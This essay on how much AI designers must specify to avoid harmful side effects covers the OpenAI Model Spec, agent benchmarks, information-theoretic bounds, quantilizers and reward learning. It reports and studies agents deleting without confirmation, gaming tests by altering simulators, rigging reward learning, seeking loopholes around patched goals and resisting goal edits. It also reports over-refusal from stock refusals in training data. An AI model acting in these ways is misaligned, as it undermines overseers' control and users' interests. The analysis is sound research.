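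Commenters also disagree about whether ordinary norms are the right ones to learn. One, replying to Barnett, argues that a superintelligence would need goals such as low impact, which people don't have in everyday life and therefore don't demonstrate in their writing. Another answers that people do write about such goals, so a model can learn what the words mean. But the difficulties with baselines and offsetting suggest that researchers have not yet settled what low impact should mean, so a model cannot learn an agreed definition from them.

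Barnett has the stronger argument about how much detail a wish needs. A current language model doesn't need definitions of a building, a mother or an explosion, and an average person's judgement is good enough for broken vases. Whether an agent acts on what it knows is a question about training, which we can't answer by arguing about how long a wish must be.

### Conduct in prose

Developers already rely on this kind of understanding when they describe in ordinary prose how their models should behave. When OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, in October 2026, it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

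Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance at the same time, but the retired guidance was about style, such as how answers should sound. It expanded the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, and added more on memories, social norms and human oversight. The cuts therefore may not mean that details matter less now that models understand more.

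That is a sensible way to save effort. OpenAI loses little by leaving tone to the model, because a user who dislikes an answer's tone can ask for another, whereas one whose files are gone may have no remedy. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) recommended controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from a model's own mistakes. That reason applies even if the model knows exactly what the user wants.

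The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He explains that the document ranks its instructions. Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that even hints from the context can override. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he reports that, according to Anthropic's model Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

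The new version also has a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Another addition prohibits the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. A well-meaning person would hardly need to be told about either loophole, so OpenAI evidently doesn't expect five values to be enough.

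Yudkowsky thought a genie that shared all its user's values would make wishing unnecessary, because it could act on those values directly. OpenAI doesn't want a model like that. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of authority, and fall back on the document's general aims when a rule is ambiguous. The 2026 version warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. If a user asks GPT to send an angry email, it may point out that the user could regret sending it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

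The user therefore still has to do part of the specifying, by answering questions. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes always-on agents that work across a user's apps. OpenAI says the underlying model is built to understand what people mean, but users still define what the agents may do on their own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before the agents act. Approving 20 actions a day at 15 seconds each would take a user five minutes a day, or about 20 hours over 240 working days. A user in a hurry might also stop reading the requests.

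Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the gap, partly because it dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he sees as more than a change of style. A virtue such as consideration for others could cover harms that no rule mentions, such as a robot breaking a vase in its way. But it is harder to test whether a model has been considerate than whether it asked before deleting a file.

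Neither kind of document changes a model by itself. Developers have to turn the text into training examples and ways of grading answers, which brings back much of the work of writing rewards. OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to teach models the five values, and Newsroom America reports that the company will share results later. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, concludes that organisations can find out how well a model follows the text only by using it.

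Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Obvious examples are also the easiest to write. To write a useful example, somebody at OpenAI has to decide, for instance, how much money an agent may spend to avoid bothering its user, and general knowledge of norms isn't enough to decide that.

### What agents do with the rules

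In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested whether agents follow simple rules about side effects. They built a simulated office called EffectWorld, with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a label for what it does to the world, and each label has a rule of conduct.

| Label | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
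| Read | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a meeting | Look at the current state first |
| Destructive | Delete a meeting, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it once the recipients have read it. A program replays everything the agent did and checks it against the labels, so nobody has to write a separate check for each task. The checks for AppWorld and WorkArena, by contrast, needed repairs for particular kinds of task. The labels take little effort to write. A developer chooses one of the four categories, marks whether repeating the call would duplicate its effect, and lists what the tool reads and changes.

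The agents did not see the labels at first, but Kovalenko and Redchych gave them the main rules in plain English, including one to confirm before any irreversible action. Despite that rule, Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests, which used the same kinds of task the researchers later trained on.

Training on correct examples raised the model's success rate on that set from 53% to 99%. On new kinds of task with distracting extra tools, it rose from 52% to 81%, and in an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, from 74% to 83%. The model's efficient habits carried over to the new tools, but its caution carried over only partly. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of familiar tools. When they added the labels to the descriptions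 the model could see, it asked for confirmation on unfamiliar tools only slightly more often.

They also trained models on examples of what not to do, covering 19 kinds of mistake, but this worked no better than further training on correct examples alone. Correct examples improved the behaviour they showed and little else. For example, a model that had learned to decline when it lacked the right tool did not learn to decline requests unrelated to its job. For models this small, then, developers still have to spell out a good deal through demonstrations.

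Training examples can also be too cautious. A small model largely stopped using tools after it was trained on widely used public data that contains many stock refusals. Its score on one part of a standard tool-use test fell from 88.0 to 31.4, and recovered to 84.8 when the researchers filtered out the refusals. Similarly, a robot does little when its impact penalty has too large a scale factor.

Larger models also make mistakes of this sort. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 test with simulated email, calendar and document services, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs even with all the supporting software switched on. They also cite a 2026 study by Li, which tested frontier agents when they didn't know whether an earlier action had gone through or when they received the same request twice. The agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of these episodes, which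 could mean paying a bill twice. In the study's comparison, an idempotency key, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, reduced repeats from 28% to 4%.

### Three causes of the same deletion

Suppose three people each ask an agent to free up space on a computer, and each loses a folder they wanted.

| What happened | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted old recordings that the owner planned to reuse | Missing instruction | Saying so, or a question from the agent |
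| The agent emptied a temporary folder and deleted documents stored elsewhere through a link inside it | Ignorance of the surroundings | Inspecting the folder, or safer software |
| The agent deleted a folder without asking, although the owner had told it to ask | Disregard of a known norm | Better training, or a block on deletion |

The link in the second case could be a Windows junction, which makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A program that deletes everything in the temporary folder may follow the junction and delete the original files. The owner had made clear that only temporary files should go, and the agent believed it was complying.

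Only the first loss is a specification problem, because the agent lacked information about what the owner wanted. General knowledge of norms wouldn't have supplied that information, since most people do delete old recordings they have finished with. In the second case, the owner could have written "check for junctions first", but that instruction is about how Windows works, not what the owner wanted. In the third, the owner had already written the necessary instruction, and repeating it probably wouldn't have helped much.

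The distinction affects how much effort a designer should put into instructions. If 20 out of 100 harmful deletions come from missing instructions, even perfect instructions would not prevent the other 80.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects in advance: side effects are hard to identify, agents often operate in places unlike those where their designers tested them, and preferences differ between individuals and cultures. The robot vacuum that caught a woman's hair illustrates the second reason, because people discovered the problem only after the product went on sale in Asia.

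Saisubramanian and colleagues' third reason, though, belongs with the missing instructions, because it concerns what people want. In their example, a robot may see that it has scratched a wall and still not know that anyone minds. A camera would not help this robot, but a language model might, because most people dislike scratched walls. The model would help much less with the recordings, where the owner's wishes were unusual.

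They also describe a method for agents that learn about side effects only from feedback after deployment. The designer leaves the task reward unchanged and sets a slack, which is how much worse the agent may do at its task to avoid harm. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 10%, a self-driving car takes the route of 22 minutes or less that splashes the fewest pedestrians. The designer chooses only one number, but someone still has to report the side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where safety is critical, because the agent puts its task ahead of avoiding side effects.

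Real failures are harder to sort into ignorance and disregard than invented ones. The repeated actions in Li's study look like ignorance, since the agents didn't know whether the first attempt had worked, and a key that makes a second attempt harmless prevented most of them. Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed deletions look more like disregard, because the model had been given the rule. Labelling the destructive tools made little difference when the tools were unfamiliar, so a failure to recognise them is unlikely to explain the deletions. A model this small may also be bad at following rules in general, which would reflect a weakness of training rather than a goal of deleting things.

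Developers often respond to all three causes by writing more text. For example, OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real addresses a mistake about the model's surroundings, the false belief that it is in a simulation. The rule may well help, since it specifies which mistake is safer to make, and it is only a few sentences long. The owner of the computer with the junction could similarly tell the agent to move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. The agent would still misunderstand the folder, but the owner could get the documents back.

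## How much information does a safe fixed objective require?

Yudkowsky expected a full description of human morality to be long but finite, and Barnett expected language models to make most of it unnecessary to write. Neither estimated how long it would be. In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues derived a minimum. They asked how many bits of information about a designer's preferences an agent needs before it can safely maximise a fixed objective, meaning a reward function that somebody settles before the agent acts and never corrects. (A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

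In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent's policy leads to an outcome, which is a complete history of what the agent will observe. For an agent that maintains a company's software, that includes every future request, data file and log. The true reward r* assigns each outcome a number from −1 to 1 according to how much the designer wants it. They call such a reward *consequentialist* because it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. A reward for imitating a person would not be consequentialist, because it would depend on the actions themselves.

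The designer sends a message about the true reward r*, such as some code or a set of comparisons, and the agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from it. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The *mutual information* between r* and r̂ is the average number of bits by which seeing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A fixed-length message must contain at least that many bits. For example, a thousand comparisons can convey at most 1,000 bits about what the designer wants.

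### Two kinds of ignorance

An agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and stays down. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result of such an agent the *contemporary value*. An agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to anybody's preferences is far more dangerous, because it may change the world beyond recognition. They call the best average result in this case the *primordial value* and expect it to be close to zero. They place a safety threshold between the two values and call any result below it catastrophic.

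One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid stays as it is. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get any change accepted. But suppose a very capable agent is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes outages rarer but a catastrophic blackout more likely.

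### A list of safe outcomes

An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The main theorem is

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ q),

where I is the mutual information, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and V is the safety threshold. The reference term q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here gives the bits needed to raise an average from q to V:

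D(V ‖ q) = V · log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

If V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a million, the designer must convey at least 2.33 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0) and q is the chance that an arbitrary outcome is safe. Suppose the attainability is one in four, so that the outcomes are split at random into four piles and only one pile will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy, and the agent will take the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy reward, so the top outcomes of the four piles must be safe half the time on average. That takes at least 2.33 bits per pile. The rewards in one pile give no information about those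 in another, so four piles take at least 9.3 bits, and the designer can't lower that total by specifying some piles carefully and neglecting the rest. With an attainability of one in a million, there are a million piles, and the minimum rises to about 2.33 million bits.

In effect, the designer is writing a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes in which each is a fallback in case the earlier ones prove impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million of them before finding one it can achieve.

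The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that an arbitrary outcome is safe | Attainability | Bits per entry | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(16 trillion) | 1 in a million | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

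The minimum in the first row is affordable. At the pace and price of Christiano and colleagues' comparisons, 2.33 million of them would take about 2,300 hours and cost $17,000, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a message of this length would be enough. The last row would require all 8 billion people on Earth to answer comparisons nonstop for 114 years.

### Where the terabytes come from

Marklund and colleagues think the coding agent is like the case in the last row. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the contingency plan needs millions or billions of outcomes, so the designer would have to supply millions or billions of terabytes.

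The long list accounts for only part of this. At 2.33 bits per entry, a list of a million entries takes 0.3 megabytes. The conclusion assumes that identifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes, which is a much stronger claim than saying that *describing* an outcome does. By the paper's formula, the information needed to identify a safe outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of all outcomes to safe ones. A log file may be enormous, but if most of its contents could change without anyone minding, the designer doesn't need to specify them.

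The computer game Minecraft, which the same researchers use as an example elsewhere, illustrates the difference. Their version of the game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. Specifying one exact arrangement takes about 1.1 gigabytes. If the designer cares about the blocks in only one cell out of a thousand, 1.1 megabytes is enough.

Safe outcomes may still be extremely rare. Nearly all arrangements of Minecraft blocks are rubble, and nearly all arrangements of the atoms in a city contain no people. So a requirement of terabytes isn't absurd, but Marklund and colleagues assume it without deriving it.

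### Rewards that have nothing in common

The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so knowing that the designer dislikes a broken vase on Monday would not help predict whether they dislike one on Tuesday. People's preferences are plainly not like this, and Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem. They sort the outcomes into groups so that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and only the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

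How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable in the same situations. Suppose each group has a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. If the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the minimum stays at 2.33 million bits.

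Marklund and colleagues assume the second case for the coding agent, reasoning that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That is reasonable for two histories that differ by one line in a log, but people's preferences also group together histories that have little else in common. "Nobody was hurt" is true of many very different histories, and an agent that cannot reach one of them can usually reach another.

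The size of the bound is also hard to reconcile with an assumption in Marklund and colleagues' November paper, that a person with enough time could write out their own preferences as a program. If that program is n bits long, no proxy can convey much more than n bits about the person's preferences, because n bits already describe them completely. A minimum of a million terabytes would therefore require a program at least that long. To acquire that many separate preferences from experience, a person would have to take in about 400 megabytes every second for 80 years. Genes could supply less than a gigabyte in total. Treating rewards as independent may be a tolerable simplification when the bound is in megabytes, but no person could hold a million terabytes of unrelated preferences.

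Assuming that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable also lengthens the list of what they must specify. People often want what already exists, such as oxygen or an unbroken vase. If this makes safe outcomes easier to reach than unsafe ones, the designer can specify less.

The other assumption is that the designer chooses the proxy without information about the environment the agent will meet. This excludes impact penalties with an inaction baseline, because the agent works out the baseline from its own surroundings. "Leave things as they would have been without you" is a short instruction that specifies a different outcome in each environment, so the designer doesn't have to list the outcomes. Such a penalty can still lead to offsetting, but a longer message about outcomes is not the only possible remedy.

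### Small errors without independence

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly pessimistic result without assuming independent rewards. They suppose that developers can guarantee that an agent's values are close to human values, and ask whether disastrous values could still satisfy that guarantee.

In the railway example, an agent controls two switches, which gives four settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1.0 will crash the trains, even though it is right about three quarters of the settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and overvaluing the worst one is still enough to make the agent choose it. If people consider some settings perfect, the agent is sure to choose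 the worst only if it is wrong about all of those as well, so more errors are tolerable.

Cross and colleagues then consider a world that varies continuously, in which the agent's values may differ from human values by more than a small tolerance only in a small region. However small the tolerance and the region, some set of values meets this condition and still leads to the worst possible state. They construct such values by adding a narrow spike to human values at that state.

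An objective that includes everything people care about can still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs those things wrongly. For example, a restaurant agent might value both the number of meals served and how much customers enjoy them, as its owner does, but weigh them differently. The highest-scoring outcome could then be to serve as many meals as possible, with nobody enjoying them. This objective differs from the proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, which omit an attribute.

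These results show what can happen. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is an unnatural construction and that they cannot say how often training would produce anything like it. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the values an agent might learn. Neural networks tend to favour simple functions, so a single spike in otherwise accurate values may well be rare. A bad exchange rate between two attributes seems a much more ordinary mistake.

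### What a model already knows

In their November 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about r* to the designer. They treat all of it as specification uncertainty, which would remain even if the designer knew every relevant fact about the world. The designer is in much the same position as someone who knows how to multiply two long numbers but hasn't worked out the answer.

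They chose not to use the agent's uncertainty because the designer usually supplies the agent's initial beliefs. Those beliefs are part of the design, so taking them for granted would mean assuming part of what the evaluation was meant to test.

The minimum in the March theorem applies to all the information the proxy conveys about the designer's preferences, whatever its source, including what a language model learned from human writing before the designer specified anything. Prior knowledge therefore doesn't lower the total required, but it can greatly reduce how much the designer must supply.

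Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured such a saving on ordinary tasks. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and let the program use a trained language model without counting the model's length. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they looked for short ones that worked. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, a program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, was enough for strong performance.

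A model trained only to predict text could do well, but reaching its best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After its developers trained it further, much shorter programs reached the same scores. The model now contained some of the information that the program previously had to supply, and people had provided part of that information during the further training.

The 151 kilobytes are encouraging for a designer who needs to convey 0.3 megabytes, but the two numbers measure different things. Vergara-Browne and colleagues scored average performance on typical inputs. A program can do well on those and still fail badly on the unusual outcome that a strong optimiser would seek out. They also did not count the work of finding each program, which may be far greater than its length suggests.

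If the requirement were a million terabytes, prior knowledge would hardly help. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Storing a million terabytes would take about 70 million such models, even if they contained only one designer's preferences.

### A little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is about an agent that finds the best policy for its proxy. They also prove that a weaker agent can do better than no agent, even with a very poor proxy.

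The weaker agent starts with a default way of choosing, which is to pick at random among the best uninformed policies. It then maximises

pressure × expected proxy reward − distance from the default,

where the distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, the agent multiplies each policy's default probability by e^(pressure × proxy reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With no pressure it keeps to the default, and as the pressure rises it concentrates on whatever the proxy rewards most.

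Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, of which 500 are mediocre, 499 are good, and one exploits a loophole. The proxy gives each mediocre plan 5 points, each good plan 8, and the loophole plan 10. These scores match the plans' true values except for the loophole plan, whose true value is −10.

| Pressure | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.5 |
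| 1 | 1.4% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 98% | −9.6 |

At first, optimization pressure mostly moves the agent from mediocre plans to good ones, because there are hundreds of good plans and only one loophole. Under more pressure, the loophole's 2 extra points outweigh its rarity, so the agent tends to choose it.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. If the default policies aren't all equally good in reality, then however few bits the designer conveys, the agent can beat the contemporary value on average with some proxy and some positive amount of pressure. Their proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to push the agent one way as the other, so a slight preference for higher proxy rewards helps on average.

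A human designer's mistakes are not random noise, and even slight optimization of a systematically wrong proxy could make outcomes worse. The theorem also doesn't specify how much to optimize or guarantee more than a tiny improvement. Finding the right amount is much like choosing the scale factor of an impact penalty, and the proxy reward doesn't indicate when optimization has gone too far.

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favour *quantilizers*, a design by Jessica Taylor in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions instead of taking the best one. If one action in a million is disastrous and the agent's values rank it first, a maximiser takes it every time, but this quantilizer takes it once in 10,000 choices.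 But the agent is just as likely to pass over the best action when that action is harmless, so if one plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer will almost always miss it.

### Correcting the objective during use

Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is to stop treating the objective as fixed. The designer can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn preferences from its surroundings.

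In the model with the piles, most of the 2.33 million bits were for outcomes that turned out to be unattainable. If the agent finds out which pile it has before consulting the designer, the minimum falls to 2.33 bits. Asking about one outcome at a time is less efficient, because most answers will be no. Still, if one outcome in 100 is safe, the agent has an even chance of finding a safe one within 69 questions. This requires the agent to describe each outcome before causing it, and the designer to judge the description correctly.

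In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested updating with language models at Google DeepMind. Van Roy, one of the three researchers behind the theorem, took part. In the usual method, people compare answers from the original model, and developers then train on those comparisons. Asghari and colleagues updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and chose pairs of answers that would be most informative to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their model did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

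The expected thousandfold reduction in feedback at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. The experiment used a larger language model trained on human feedback in place of people, and measured how often that model preferred the new answers. The results support the idea that each piece of feedback is worth more when it is timely, but they don't show that timely feedback prevents side effects.

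Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can consult a mentor before it acts, because a mistake could be irreversible. They judged the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of its chances at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

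*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. When the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent's safety approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. This also requires the mentor's action in one situation to be nearly as safe in a similar one, which independent rewards rule out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. The agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has asked about, and otherwise asks.

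An agent that maximises a reward while still learning it may also have a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking would bring the child 10 points and medicine 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child asks the mother and gets the easier goal without learning anything.

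Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. They show that an agent may accept a result that is worse by every reward function it is considering, if doing so steers the learning towards a goal it can easily satisfy. The safe alternative is a process whose answer depends only on facts the agent cannot change. For example, if a child's parents already agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

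An agent can gain by influencing the answers even if it can't change the average answer. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one the agent wants to win, but the agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is easy. Updating can therefore save the designer a great many bits, but only if the agent can't gain by influencing the answers.

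### Measuring a catastrophe

The March theorem uses the primordial value to define catastrophe. By November, Marklund and colleagues had come to regard that kind of definition as a mistake, because it relies on a possibly correct guess about what a supremely capable agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world.

The new definition has two reference values. The *baseline value* is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a history of the world unrelated to the designer's preferences. The definition uses the history whose probability distribution has the shortest description in a programming language. In Minecraft, 12 characters of Python are enough to make every arrangement of blocks equally likely, and an arrangement drawn that way will almost certainly contain no buildings or parks.

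An agent's performance is then η-catastrophic if

performance ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal),

where η runs from 0 to 1. Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a small grid world in which people have already moved things towards a state they like and will go on doing so. The baseline is about 7.8 points, of which 4.1 come from how good the present state already is and 3.7 from the improvements still to come. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that breaks something worth 0.08 points reaches an η of about 0.01, while one that undoes everything people have achieved and would have achieved reaches 1.

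They also considered measuring from the worst possible result, as Cross and colleagues do when they call an outcome fully catastrophic. But that is the result an agent would pursue if its goal were to harm its designer as much as possible. For a Minecraft player who is terrified of spiders, the worst city is one in which every building looks like a giant spider. An agent that only needs the blocks for something else is very unlikely to build that city, but it might flatten the player's real one, which would already be catastrophic.

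A drawback of the definition is that it can treat a small risk of disaster the same as a certain minor loss, because performance is an average that the designer takes before the agent runs. A design with a 1% chance of destroying everything has an η of 0.01, as does one that is certain to break the equivalent of one vase.

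## Does the burden grow with capability and with general-purpose goals?

A more capable agent can do more damage with a flawed reward function, but it may also understand a short instruction that a weaker agent would misread. Which effect is larger depends partly on how general the agent's goal is. A company could give either agent a narrow task, such as paying this month's invoices, or a general-purpose goal, such as running the business well.

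| Agent | Told to pay this month's invoices | Told to run the company well |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | May pay a bill twice. A short list of permitted actions prevents most harm. | Fails at most of the work. Its mistakes are haphazard and usually easy to see. |
| Strong | May find a way to make unpaid bills look paid. The owner can still limit its access. | Can hire, borrow, lobby and buy competitors. Nobody can list its options in advance. |

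An agent that can choose among 10 actions at each step has 1,000 possible plans if it looks three steps ahead and 10 billion if it looks ten steps ahead. If its owner permits 100 actions, those numbers rise to a million and 100 billion billion. A designer doesn't need a separate term for each plan, since a single ban on fraud rules out a great many. But nobody can look through that many plans to find out which bans are missing.

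### Better search makes more terms worth writing

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that lists of hand-written prohibitions were unlikely to scale to more advanced AI, because they are usually incomplete and more capable systems are better at finding the gaps. They expected AI to remain limited to narrow domains, where a designer can list everything the agent should not do, unless it had a reliable way to avoid unnecessary changes.

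The example with 10,000 possible harms illustrates how fast the work could grow. The designer's best choice was to write 20 terms if omitted harms happened only by accident, and all 10,000 if the agent was certain to find the 1% of omissions that raised its reward. Suppose instead that the agent finds each of those reward-raising omissions with probability s. A term against the k-th harm then saves about $1,000/k + $100 × s and costs $50 to write.

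| Chance of finding a profitable omission | Terms worth writing | Cost of writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | $1,000 |
| 25% | 40 | $2,000 |
| 45% | 200 | $10,000 |
| 49% | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $500,000 |

Going from no search to 25% doubles the designer's work, and going from 25% to 50% multiplies it by 250. With different invented prices, the jump would come somewhere other than 50%, but a designer whose list was long enough for one generation of agents could still find it far too short for the next.

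### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this might look to programmers who patch a goal as they go. They give an AI the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. Further patches lead it to plan a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise the drug.

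After the programmers penalise persuasion too, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. It keeps getting smarter until it can stop people from editing its goal. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

Penalising an AI's highest-scoring plan doesn't remove the reason it scored well, so the AI tends to choose a very similar plan that just escapes the penalty. According to Arbital, this is likely when an agent searches for plans by their results, in a domain too complicated for anyone to describe all the similar plans, with a goal that doesn't fully capture what people value. Noughts and crosses is simple enough to avoid the problem, because if a designer penalises playing in the centre, anyone can check that no other square works almost the same way.

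Businesses sometimes behave this way, switching to a barely legal practice when a government bans a profitable one. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early case from AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and more than once, when the rules changed to block a strategy, it found a similar one.

### When errors outweigh values

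Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They think misspecification is inevitable because human preferences are vague and depend on context. Even if the objective were perfect, a trained model would not pursue it exactly, because the model has a limited size, learns from a sample of the world and stops training before it reaches the best solution.

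These gaps may do little harm when optimisation is weak. Suppose a proxy gives each plan its true value, between 0 and 10, plus an error that is nearly always tiny but is 100 for one plan in a million. An agent that compares 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one of these plans with a large error. An agent that compares 10 million almost certainly finds one and chooses it, whatever its true value. The extra search is then useless if plans with large errors are no worse than average, and harmful if they are worse.

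Maier and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have proved such results only for particular probability distributions. But they consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy for human preferences can go wrong in so many ways. Nobody can calculate beforehand where the harm begins, since that would require knowing the true goal. They therefore suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's size, to leave a safety margin. But a developer who doesn't know where the harm begins can't tell how large the margin is, and may give up useful abilities for a limit that is still too high.

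### Ways the burden could shrink

The environment reward, as Lindner and colleagues define it, applies to every task, so designers could pay for it once. A list of 1,000 terms at $50 each would cost $50,000, which is far too much for a single cleaning robot but only five cents a task if a general-purpose system uses the list for a million tasks. A general-purpose system can therefore lower the cost per task even if a general-purpose goal makes the list longer. The saving is smaller if the terms depend on the task. For example, a rule against deleting files protects most users but gets in the way of someone who wants to free up space.

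A capable agent might also work out most of the list itself. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI that has seen enough patches could infer very different ones, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. If so, the programmers in the heroin story could have stopped after a few patches. The Arbital article accepts that an agent that had learned everything relevant about human values would need only one instruction, to pursue the goal but avoid low-value ways of doing so. But it says examples written by people probably would not teach the agent that much. For example, the word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules.

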